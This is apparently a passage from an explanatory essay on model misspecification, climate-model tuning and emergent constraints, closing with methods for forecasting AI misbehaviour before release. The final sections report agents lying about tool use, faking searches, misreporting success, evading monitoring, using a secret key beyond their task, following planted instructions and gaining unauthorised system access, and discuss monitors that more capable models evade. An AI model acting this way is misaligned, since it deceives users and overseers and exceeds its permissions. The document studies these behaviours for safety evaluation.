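The left side does not contain θ, so the right side must have the same value for every θ. In the earlier example with 16 incident reports, the two surviving combinations each had a prior of one sixth, a likelihood of 0.0992 and a posterior of one half, so the right side is 0.033 for both. A network that gave them posteriors of 90% and 10% would produce 0.018 and 0.165. Training can penalise this inconsistency on real data without anyone knowing the true parameters. The penalty requires a likelihood, either a formula or a learned approximation, and assumes it is right.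 It can therefore correct a network that extrapolates badly, but not a simulator that leaves out clustering.

Other methods try to learn the simulator's error. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) trains an error model together with the posterior on several unlabelled observations. *Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (Jang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to make simulated data look real and another to make real data look simulated, so that an ordinary posterior network can analyse the real data.

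A translation that swapped mild and severe outbreaks could match the overall distribution of real outbreaks while attaching the wrong infection rate to each. Jang and colleagues discourage such swaps by translating simulated data to resemble real data and back, then checking that the original parameters are still recoverable. In tests on a pendulum with friction and on laboratory wind and light tunnels, this improved the estimates more consistently than matching distributions alone. The researchers knew the true parameters in these tests and used them to score the estimates. In ordinary use, the method assumes that each translated simulation still belongs with its original parameter value, which unlabelled data cannot confirm.

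Text that accompanies the data, such as health bulletins, may also help. *MA-SBI* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) learns a correction from this text and subtracts it from the observations before inference. The text has to predict how the simulator is wrong without directly predicting what it simulates. To learn the correction, the basic method needs real observations paired with simulator runs at the same inputs. On a benchmark with four known types of simulator error, each described in a sentence, it did about as well as inference does when there is no such error. A variant for real Covid-19 data lowered the average penalty for poor predictions from 6.93 to 3.16.

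Another method, called RoPE, did better when the error was a delay in reporting weekend infections. RoPE learns from a small set of real observations with known parameters. For incident reports, these could come from months in which auditors examined every agent session and counted the true number of incidents.

### Errors that tests of fit can miss

The posterior predictive check described earlier can reveal an incompatible model, but only if it tests a feature of the data that the model fails to reproduce. At a rate of 16 reports a month, simulated 24-month records have means close to 16, as does the real record. The simulated variances are also around 16, give or take about 5, but the real variance is 80. The model therefore easily passes a check on the mean but badly fails one on the variance. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (2026) makes the general point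 that a check's ability to detect misspecification depends on which functions of the data the analyst tests.

ABC offers two further warning signs. The acceptance rate of an incompatible model falls irregularly as the analyst tightens the tolerance, because no parameter value can make the simulations match the observed data. Plain and regression-adjusted ABC may also disagree. More general tests compare whole data sets. In the classifier two-sample test, a network tries to distinguish real data from simulated data, and if it succeeds, the simulator is detectably wrong. Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026) caution in *Unknown Unknowns* that a classifier can succeed by exploiting a tiny difference that is irrelevant to the question.

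With a small data set, a wrong model can pass a test. In simulations with a different test, *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) found that more data made a wrong model easier to detect, while more unknown parameters made it harder. An AI threat model is likely to have few observations and many unknowns, so passing a test would be weak evidence that the model is correct. Running many tests helps, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm. With twenty independent tests at the 5% level, a correct model has a 64% chance of failing at least one.

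A failed test seldom shows which part of the model is wrong, as with the deaths missing from the German Covid-19 simulation. With neural methods, the error may be in the network rather than the simulator.

Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recommend splitting the data along a meaningful boundary, such as between experiments or energy ranges, instead of at random. Cosmologists fit their standard model to light from the early universe and use it to predict how fast the universe is expanding now. The prediction disagrees with direct measurements, and they are still debating whether the physics or the measurements are wrong. A company could similarly fit its model to incidents among coding agents and test whether it predicts incidents among agents that handle customer accounts. This is a harder test than predicting a random sample of the same reports, because a model that fits only patterns specific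 to one department should fail it.

Some of the remedies can hide new phenomena. In 1998, two teams of astronomers expected to measure a slowdown in the universe's expansion and instead found that it was accelerating. They would have missed this if they had treated the mismatch as an error and adjusted for it. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues give this example and advise testing any plausible physical explanation before correcting for a discrepancy. Similarly, a cluster of AI incident reports that an adjustment parameter absorbs as noise could be the first sign of a new kind of misbehaviour.

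No test of fit can confirm that a simulator's mechanism is correct, because a model may reproduce every observed distribution through a process that does not exist. This matters little if the analyst only wants to predict more data of the same kind, but a great deal if she wants to predict something else. Climate scientists face this problem when they tune a model to a stand-in for the quantity they need, and safety researchers face it when they rely on tests of AI models that may behave differently once deployed. Two simulators of the step from undetected misbehaviour to large-scale harm could predict the same incident reports and audit results, and so score the same on tests of fit, yet differ a thousandfold in the harm they predict.

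## What goes wrong when a model is tuned to a stand-in for the quantity that matters?

Nobody can yet observe how much the planet will warm if carbon dioxide doubles, so climate scientists check their models against a proxy, the warming that has already happened. A good match is reassuring if the modellers did not tune the model to produce it. If they did, the model may match past warming and still be wrong about the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg has described in detail how it tuned its model to match past warming.

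### From seven degrees to three

In 2013, modellers at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology corrected several programming errors in the atmospheric part of their Earth system model. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*, report that the corrected version had a climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) of about 7°C, twice that of its predecessor. Low clouds over the tropical oceans reflect sunlight, and in the new version they vanished quickly as the simulated planet warmed. The predecessor already overestimated twentieth-century warming, so the new version was bound to overestimate it by more.

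The team decided to bring the model's sensitivity down to about 3°C. Measuring sensitivity in the full model takes weeks or months, so they ran the atmosphere alone, once with normal sea temperatures and once with the seas 4°C warmer, and compared how much heat escaped to space. These runs finished overnight, so the team could check the sensitivity after every change. The most effective control was the rate at which small convective clouds mix with the surrounding air. Other changes pushed the sensitivity back up to nearly 5°C, but the final version had a sensitivity of about 2.8°C. In 100 simulations of the period since 1850, the model's average temperature follows the observed record closely.

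A match with the record is weaker evidence that a model is good if the model was tuned to produce it. Suppose a good model would match the record 80% of the time without tuning, and a bad one 20% of the time. A match would then multiply the odds that the model is good by four. If the modellers keep adjusting the model until it matches, both probabilities approach 100% and the match barely changes the odds.

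The Max Planck case is a little better, because the team tuned the model toward a sensitivity chosen from their collective experience, not to the temperature curve itself. A model with a sensitivity of 3°C could still have failed to match the temperature record, though the team would presumably then have kept tuning.

### The same past with a different future

A model can also match past warming through two errors that cancel out. The section on FaIR showed that strong cooling from aerosols can hide a high sensitivity. This matters for a forecast if the errors stop cancelling, and aerosols are unlikely to keep pace with carbon dioxide because governments restrict aerosols to protect people's health.

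Mauritsen and Roeckner give a rough formula for warming while the oceans are still absorbing heat. In the notation used for FaIR, it is

T ≈ F / (κ + u),

where F is the forcing, κ is the extra heat lost to space per degree of warming, and u is the heat that the deep ocean takes up per degree. The table uses their values for κ, u and the aerosols, and assumes that greenhouse gases supply 3 watts per square metre today and 6 watts later on.

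| | Sensitivity near 3°C | Sensitivity near 7°C |
|---|---|---|
| Heat lost to space per degree, κ (watts) | 1.65 | 0.85 |
| Aerosol cooling (watts) | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| Warming today | 0.9°C | 0.8°C |
| Warming at 6 watts, same aerosols | 2.0°C | 2.5°C |
| Warming at 6 watts, no aerosols | 2.3°C | 3.3°C |

The two versions differ by at most a tenth of a degree today, but they differ by one degree if greenhouse forcing doubles and the aerosols disappear.

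Mauritsen and Roeckner tested this alternative year by year in a simple two-layer climate model. With a sensitivity of 7°C and the original aerosols, the planet warmed about half a degree too much. Stronger aerosol cooling corrected the total warming but made the simulated planet too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then levelled off, while greenhouse gases kept rising, so the two could not cancel in every decade. The error therefore shows up in the year-by-year temperatures but not in the total warming. The rate at which the planet is gaining heat did not distinguish the two versions, because both came close to the observed rate.

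This is evidence against one pair of cancelling errors, given one assumed history of aerosols. The researchers call a match with past warming a "necessary, but insufficient" test of a climate model.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which models have passed even that test without being tuned to it. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 23 modelling centres, in which 35% called twentieth-century warming an important target during development and 30% said they would not consider it at all. The paper recommends that centres document their tuning more systematically and that researchers take tuning into account when they compare models.

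Undocumented choices can also distort a whole collection of models. Mauritsen and Roeckner argue that a random development process would occasionally produce very sensitive models, but the two generations before theirs contained fewer of these than they would expect. Centres may have discarded such models, as the Max Planck team did with its 7°C version. If so, an analyst who builds a prior from the surviving models and then compares it with the temperature record would be using the same data twice, and her posterior would be too narrow.

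### Precise and wrong

Tuning also changes what a model's parameters mean. O’Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, shows this with a machine so simple that we can follow every step of the error. The example comes from his work with Brynjarsdóttir. The machine turns effort x into work, and friction wastes more of the effort as x rises:

real work = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The simulator leaves out friction, so it predicts work = βx. The parameter β has a physical meaning, the machine's efficiency before friction takes effect, and its true value is 0.65. An analyst who ignores the discrepancy and fits the line to noisy measurements, at efforts between 0.1 and 4, gets these results:

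| Measurements | Estimate of β | Stated standard deviation | Standard deviations from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3.0 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 4.7 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 6.6 |

More data make the analyst more confident in a wrong value. With unlimited data, her estimate would settle at 0.565. If she had measured only at efforts between 2 and 6, where friction matters more, it would have settled at 0.529. The estimate describes the machine's average performance over the range she studied, and she has mistaken the effect of friction for a property of β.

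The wrong β can even predict better than the true one. At an effort of 6, the machine does 3.0 units of work. The tuned line gives 3.4, while a line with the true β gives 3.9 because it omits friction and the true β doesn't compensate for that. A successful prediction is therefore weak evidence that the parameters behind it are correct. The same applies to the cloud-mixing rate in the Max Planck model. The team placed no limits on individual cloud processes while tuning, and they acknowledge that the tuned processes may differ from independent estimates.

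Adding a flexible discrepancy term, as Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed, makes the posterior for β much wider. The posterior no longer gets worse with more data, though in this example it still misses the true value. Predictions are good inside the measured range, but outside it they do not improve with more data, because for any β some discrepancy fits the measurements perfectly. O'Hagan advises building in what one knows about the error. Here, the analyst knows that friction wastes no work at zero effort and more as effort rises. She needs such knowledge for the range where she wants to predict as well as the range where she has data, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

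### Using the disagreement between models

Climate scientists have another use for proxies, which doesn't involve tuning any single model. They take all the world's climate models and look for something observable that differs between them in step with their future warming. They then fit a line,

future warming = a + b × observable,

and read off the future warming at the value observed in the real world. This is an emergent constraint. No single model contains the relationship, which appears only when researchers compare many of them.

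*Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming* (Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues, 2024) compares 59 climate models. Those with a higher climate sensitivity tended to warm faster between 1981 and 2014, with a correlation of 0.68. The observed warming was 0.18°C per decade, which corresponds on the fitted line to a sensitivity of 2.7°C, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 3.9°C.

The calculation resembles the regression adjustment used in ABC, with climate models in place of simulations drawn from a prior. But research centres built these models, often from shared code, and *Evaluating Emergent Constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity* (Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein, 2017) cites an estimate that a quarter to a half of one generation were functionally redundant. In a small sample, such redundancy makes strong chance correlations much more likely. Among 28 independent models,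 a correlation of 0.42 or more in either direction would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If the 28 amount to only 14 independent models, it would arise nearly 14% of the time. *How Are Emergent Constraints Quantifying Uncertainty and What Do They Leave Behind?* (Williamson and Sansom, 2019) concludes that the usual statistical assumptions are hard to defend and understate the uncertainty.

Researchers can also search through thousands of model outputs. If they tested 200 observables unrelated to future warming at the 5% level, about ten would pass by chance, and the researchers would report those ten.

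### Eleven constraints meet new models

A new generation of models offers a check on such findings. Modelling centres run the same experiments in successive rounds of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5* (Schlund, Lauer and colleagues, 2020) recalculated 11 published constraints using models from the sixth round, which all the constraints predate. The 66% ranges for climate sensitivity were 51% wider on average than in the fifth round, and the best estimates were 12% higher. Eight of the constraints were statistically significant at the 5% level on the older models, and five were significant on the newer ones.

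The results for individual constraints varied widely. The table gives the share of the differences in sensitivity between models that each observable accounts for.

| Observable | Fifth round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| How the brightness of tropical low clouds responds to sea temperature | 38% | 12% |
| Cloud cover in the tropics compared with southern mid-latitudes | 38% | 18% |
| Excess rainfall in the south-east Pacific | 33% | under 1% |
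| Year-to-year variability of global temperature | 31% | 1% |
| Large-scale mixing of air low in the tropical atmosphere | 28% | 3% |
| How low cloud cover responds to seasonal sea temperatures | 5% | 62% |

The last of these shows how unreliable small samples can be. The observable accounted for 38% of the differences across the fifth-round models used in the original study, but only 5% after Schlund and colleagues added 11 more models from the same round. But it then did better than any other constraint when applied to the new round.

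Chance probably explains some of the failures, but Schlund and colleagues also suggest a physical reason. In the older models, most of the disagreement about sensitivity came from low subtropical clouds. In the newer ones, clouds over the Southern Ocean also matter, and an observable that tracks subtropical clouds carries little information about them. On this view, the old constraints were overconfident because the old models were too simple. Schlund and colleagues recommend treating each constraint as evidence about the process it measures, not about the planet's overall sensitivity.

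#### Checking the explanation separately

Caldwell and colleagues had already examined 19 constraints by asking whether each worked for the reason its discoverers gave. They split its correlation with sensitivity into parts:

corr(X, S) = Σ (σ_j / σ_S) × corr(X, T_j)

X is the observable, S is the sensitivity and T_j is the contribution of one process, such as the reflection of sunlight by clouds. Each process is weighted in proportion to how much it varies between models. If a constraint is supposed to work through low clouds, most of its correlation should come from the cloud terms.

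The explanation held up for four of the 19. Six others were doubtful because their correlation came from unexpected processes or changed with the choice of models, and another six had no testable explanation. One observable whose explanation did not hold up was based on low cloud cover. Cloud cover contributed as predicted, but changes in how strongly the clouds scatter light cancelled this contribution.

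Five of the 19 were old enough for Caldwell and colleagues to test on models that had played no part in their discovery, and only one passed. It was Volodin's 2008 proposal that the contrast in cloud cover between the tropics and the southern mid-latitudes predicts sensitivity, and Caldwell and colleagues call its logic "dubious". In the table above, this constraint weakened but remained significant, so it has now held up in two new generations of models without a convincing explanation. The explanation for the large-scale mixing index passed Caldwell's check, but the index's correlation almost disappeared in the sixth round. Because a constraint can pass either kind of test and fail the other, both are needed.

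Tuning may account for some of these correlations. Modellers adjust their clouds until the planet as a whole reflects the right amount of sunlight, so a model with too little cloud in one region may end up with too much in another. Caldwell and colleagues describe a constraint based on the southern hemisphere's energy balance that worked in one generation of models and failed in the next. It relied on a link between clouds in two regions, and later research found that this link seemed to come from how modellers had tuned their models more than from the climate itself.

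#### A second cause that stopped being constant

The constraint based on temperature variability deserved better odds, because its proposers derived it from theory before testing it. Random weather pushes the planet's temperature up and down. A sensitive planet loses extra heat slowly, so each push moves it further and lasts longer. The theory measures this with

Ψ = σ_T / √(−log α),

where σ_T is the standard deviation of yearly temperatures and α is the correlation between one year and the next. It predicts that sensitivity is proportional to Ψ / σ_Q, where σ_Q is the strength of the random pushes. On the fifth-round models, the original study used Ψ alone and put the sensitivity at 2.8°C, give or take 0.6°C.

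Using Ψ alone assumes that σ_Q is unrelated to sensitivity. *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints* (Williamson, Cox and colleagues, 2024) found that this held for the fifth-round models, where the correlation between the two was −0.09. In the sixth round it was −0.58. The more sensitive models tended to have weaker random pushes, which hid their sensitivity, since a model with twice the sensitivity and pushes half as strong would have the same Ψ.

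When Williamson and colleagues divided Ψ by σ_Q, a strong relationship reappeared in both generations. They conclude that the theory is sound and that the shortcut caused the failure. But nobody can yet estimate σ_Q for the real planet accurately enough to use the corrected relationship. As with the incident reports, the observable depends on the product of two unknowns.

### An error that all the models share

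Armour and colleagues argue that the constraint from recent warming gives estimates of climate sensitivity that are biased low. It had seemed the safest of the constraints because it has an obvious physical basis, that a more sensitive planet should warm faster, and because it gave similar answers in both generations of models. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment used it as a main reason for lowering the upper end of its range for climate sensitivity.

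Between 1981 and 2014, the western tropical Pacific warmed strongly while the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean cooled. Warming in those cooling regions would have amplified global warming, largely through changes in cloud, so the planet warmed more slowly than it would have with a more even pattern. The models generally fail to reproduce this pattern and warm more evenly. Applying a line fitted across them to the real planet means assuming that it warmed as evenly as they did.

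Armour and colleagues ran the atmospheres of eight models with the observed sea temperatures. All eight then behaved as if their sensitivity were low, at 2.1°C on average, including models whose long-term sensitivity is high. The researchers estimate that each model would have warmed at close to the observed rate if it had produced the right pattern, which leaves almost no correlation between recent warming and long-term sensitivity. They also examined simulations that pushed one complete model towards the real pattern, either by adjusting its southern winds or by adding Antarctic meltwater, and found that its warming slowed too.

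Recent warming is therefore much weaker evidence about sensitivity than the IPCC assumed. Other evidence still counts against very high values, notably how much the planet cooled at the height of the last ice age. A separate assessment that did not use this kind of constraint put the sensitivity between about 2 and 5°C.

The finding is also relevant to the Max Planck model. Mauritsen and Roeckner had written that the remaining way for a very sensitive model to match the temperature record was to have a stronger pattern effect. If a model spreads its warming too evenly, tuning it to the observed total warming will make its sensitivity too low, just as ignoring friction lowered β.

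A comparison with the real oceans revealed this. Testing the constraint on a new generation of models could not have done so, because the new models had the same fault as the old ones.

### What makes a stand-in usable

Researchers use proxies because the alternative is to wait for the harm they want to prevent. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020), a review of the method, stresses its "huge promise" as well as its dangers, and notes that decades of better models have not removed the wide disagreement about future warming. Even in Schlund's test, five of the 11 constraints remained significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one significant constraint in every two such sets.

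There is also a case for tuning, since leaving the sensitivity at 7°C would have meant publishing projections that the team had good reason to disbelieve. According to a commentary on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, ruling out such a high value is probably justified, but tuning to a specific value within the accepted range is not. This is close to the logic of history matching, and I find it persuasive, provided that the modellers disclose the tuning and nobody later counts the match as a success.

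A usable proxy needs a mechanism that researchers can check without relying on the correlation between the proxy and its target. For low clouds, they can run detailed simulations of a small patch of atmosphere to test the theory that warming thins the cloud. Similarly, an AI company that uses monitoring alerts as a proxy for how often its agents misbehave could plant known cases of misbehaviour and count how many trigger an alert.

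The proxy and the target must also share their main causes, and keep sharing them under the forecast conditions. Suppose a company's agents misbehave 100 times a month and its monitors catch 40%, which gives 40 alerts. A more capable model misbehaves 200 times but hides it better, so the monitors catch 10% and the proxy, alerts, falls to 20 even though misbehaviour has doubled. Random weather caused the same problem in the sixth-round climate models, where a second cause changed along with the one researchers wanted to measure. AI benchmarks can have this problem too.

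Finally, the proxy has to pass a test on data that were not used to choose or tune it, and those data should come from the real system. For alerts, the company could use the alert count to predict the number of incidents among newly deployed agents, then check the prediction by auditing a random sample of their sessions. If the company has trained its agents to set off fewer alerts, a falling count no longer shows that they behave better, and the company will need a second measure that was not used in training.

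## Which parts of an AI threat can already be simulated, and how accurately?

The first step of the AI chain, in which a model acts against its instructions, is the easiest to simulate because the developer can run the model as often as needed before release. Putting the model in realistic situations is hard, because nobody knows exactly what users will ask of a new model. OpenAI therefore reuses what people asked of the previous model, and its researchers have compared the resulting forecasts with what happened after release.

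### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method deployment simulation. The company had started using it before releases by June, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
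2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, and add any to the list of known kinds.
4. For each kind on the list, count the share of replies that show it. This share is the forecast.
5. After release, count again in real conversations with the new model.

The method estimates no parameters, so it is forward simulation rather than inference. But its last step is an out-of-sample test, which few of the epidemic studies included.

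Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data. The sample excluded business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files. Another OpenAI model labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as helping with violent crime, fabricating facts or lying about the results of a tool.

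For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts publicly before the release. They later improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026. This was after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so the outcomes could not have influenced the new forecasts. The researchers later found two errors in the figures they were using for comparison, and correcting them made their method look worse. For the earlier models, they worked out retrospectively what the method would have predicted.

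### How good the forecasts were

A developer may first want to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI's usual test uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and covers only disallowed content, such as hate speech. In 13 cases, the real rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases (92%), and the usual test did so in seven (54%).

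Three of the usual test's six misses concern extremist content. No model failed any of the test's prompts on that topic, so the test could not predict a change. Without these three cases, deployment simulation predicts the direction correctly in nine of ten cases, and the usual test in seven. With smaller changes included, the scores are 20 and 16 out of 27. Deployment simulation is probably better at predicting direction, but the evidence is from few cases, and only four of the 13 larger changes belong to the GPT-5.4 forecasts.

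The method also predicts the rates themselves. Across 60 pairs of a misbehaviour and a model, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to achieve here than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

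The table shows some of the successes and failures, as rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming unchanged rates. It was for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. The score is the same kind of logarithmic penalty used to train the neural networks described earlier, so it penalises mistakes about common misbehaviour most. Most of the simulation's loss came from fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

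The simulation was more accurate than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. The comparison on large changes favours the simulation somewhat, because assuming no change is bound to do badly there. Still, a developer most needs to know about large changes, and cannot tell beforehand which rates will change.

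### The largest miss

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated replies would have revealed it before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation predicted that the behavior would almost disappear, falling to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The real rate tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

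To find out why, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own deployment. This let them split each error into two factors:

actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / rate on its own conversations) × (rate on its own conversations / forecast)

The first factor compares GPT-5.4 in real use and in the simulation, on the same kind of conversation. Any difference beyond chance must come from the test environment, such as a tool that works differently. The second factor shows the effect of using conversations that people had with the older model.

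The test environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from what runs ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since fixed.

The first factor measures what Kennedy and O'Hagan called the discrepancy. Most scientists have to guess its size, but OpenAI could measure it because its simulator contains the same model that it later released. This measurement comes too late to correct the forecast for that model. A developer could use the discrepancy measured on one model to correct the forecast for the next, but the correction would fail if the new model used its tools differently.

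Changes in what people ask also matter. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this variation. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

The comparison cannot reveal mistakes in the labelling, because the same grader labelled the forecasts and the outcomes. If the grader missed half of all lies about tools, the forecast and observed rates would both be half as high as they should be and would still match. The method therefore predicts how often the grader will flag a model, which is a proxy for how often the model misbehaves.

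### From chat to agents

An agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot because it may call hundreds of tools that read or change files and websites. The developer cannot run an unreleased model on live systems, since the model could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

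They then ran a test similar to the classifier test described earlier, showing a judge, also a language model, a real continuation and a simulated one and asking which was real. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had them all. A judge that could not tell them apart would choose it 50% of the time. The sessions were limited to those from OpenAI's own staff for which the company had the complete code.

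OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a forecast of this kind. The company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and Sol received 73, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 30% to 69% because of chance alone. "Severe" means that a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it, such as disabling a monitoring system. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

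The simulation suggests a smaller improvement than some tests designed to provoke misbehaviour do. In one, agents found a message board with instructions to act improperly. Sol followed them in 52% of runs, and Astra never did. Both results can be true, because a model can learn to resist one kind of temptation and still overstep in everyday work. Only the simulation estimates how often people at the company will encounter a problem.

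The estimate of *a*, the probability that an agent acts against its instructions, also depends heavily on which behaviour counts. Astra received severe flags in 0.063% of tasks and milder ones in 13.62%, more than 200 times as many. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. About 2% contained severe misreporting of success, and about 2% severe evasion of monitoring. Each rate is about 30 times Astra's rate of severe flags, but the models, users and definitions all differ. Anyone building a threat model has to specify which kind of misbehaviour could lead to large-scale harm before choosing between such numbers.

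Researchers outside the AI companies can attempt deployment simulation with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with each of three GPT-5 models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. They are accurate enough for a rough independent check of chatbots, but nobody has shown that old chat records can be used to check agents.

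### Misbehaviour too rare to appear in a test

If a model fails catastrophically once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has a 90% chance of containing no failures. But popular models answer billions of queries a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures at that scale from smaller tests by measuring how near each test prompt comes to causing one.

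A model's answers vary, so a prompt that it usually refuses may succeed once in a thousand attempts. Jones and colleagues call the share of answers that show the misbehaviour the prompt's elicitation probability, p. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and look at the prompts with the highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a straight line at this end of the distribution:

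log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

The constants a and b describe the line, and this a has nothing to do with the first step of the AI chain. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Converting this score back to a probability gives a forecast for the most dangerous prompt among n. The line comes from assuming a Gumbel distribution, one of the standard distributions for extreme values, so Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method.

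Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts. One in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.001. A line through these two points gives:

| Prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | forecast |

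The forecast is sensitive to a few measurements. If the second measurement had been 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been 0.06, nearly three times as high. The real method fits the line to the ten highest scores, which reduces this sensitivity but does not eliminate it.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using generated prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by a factor of thousands on average. The method predicted the share of prompts that would exceed a given danger level more accurately, with average errors of about a factor of six or seven.

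Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, because they make a model look safe. The bell curve's estimates of the share of dangerous prompts were also off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. As with synthetic likelihood, the bell curve describes ordinary cases well but extreme ones badly.

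The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ. Attackers learn from failed attempts, and ordinary users find new uses for a more capable model, so the assumption will often be wrong. It is most plausible for the everyday use that deployment simulation samples. Williams and colleagues suggest extending their own method by having the developer oversample risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling.

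#### Newer ways of finding rare failures

Measuring a small elicitation probability by asking again and again is expensive. The method described earlier from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, which samples from a steered model, needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It weights each harmful answer by

probability under the original model / probability under the steered model.

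Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the steered model gives one once in ten. Among 500 steered answers, about 50 are harmful. If each harmful answer has a weight of 0.001, the estimate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, the tester would probably have seen no harmful ones.

The paper also shows that testing one answer per prompt can miss many requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most likely reply. Over 10,000 varied replies to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. Harmless rewording of a prompt could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another.

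Steering requires access to the model's internal workings. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the model's replies. It approaches a rare event in stages, much as ABC can approach a small tolerance. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme replies, generates similar prompts and repeats. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, and half the prompts after three stages reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one in 2,000. The researchers tested the method on replies that were far too long or endlessly repetitive, using as few as 200 queries. The tests included two commercial models.

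They warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use, because their prompts come from an artificial distribution. Any rate depends on which cases are sampled, even when every failure is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found three of them in about 141,000 transcripts of tests where it thought Claude might have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the same four incidents at that level of seriousness, a rate of one in 120 million. Neither figure measures how often customers' agents cause such incidents.

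### When a model recognises the test

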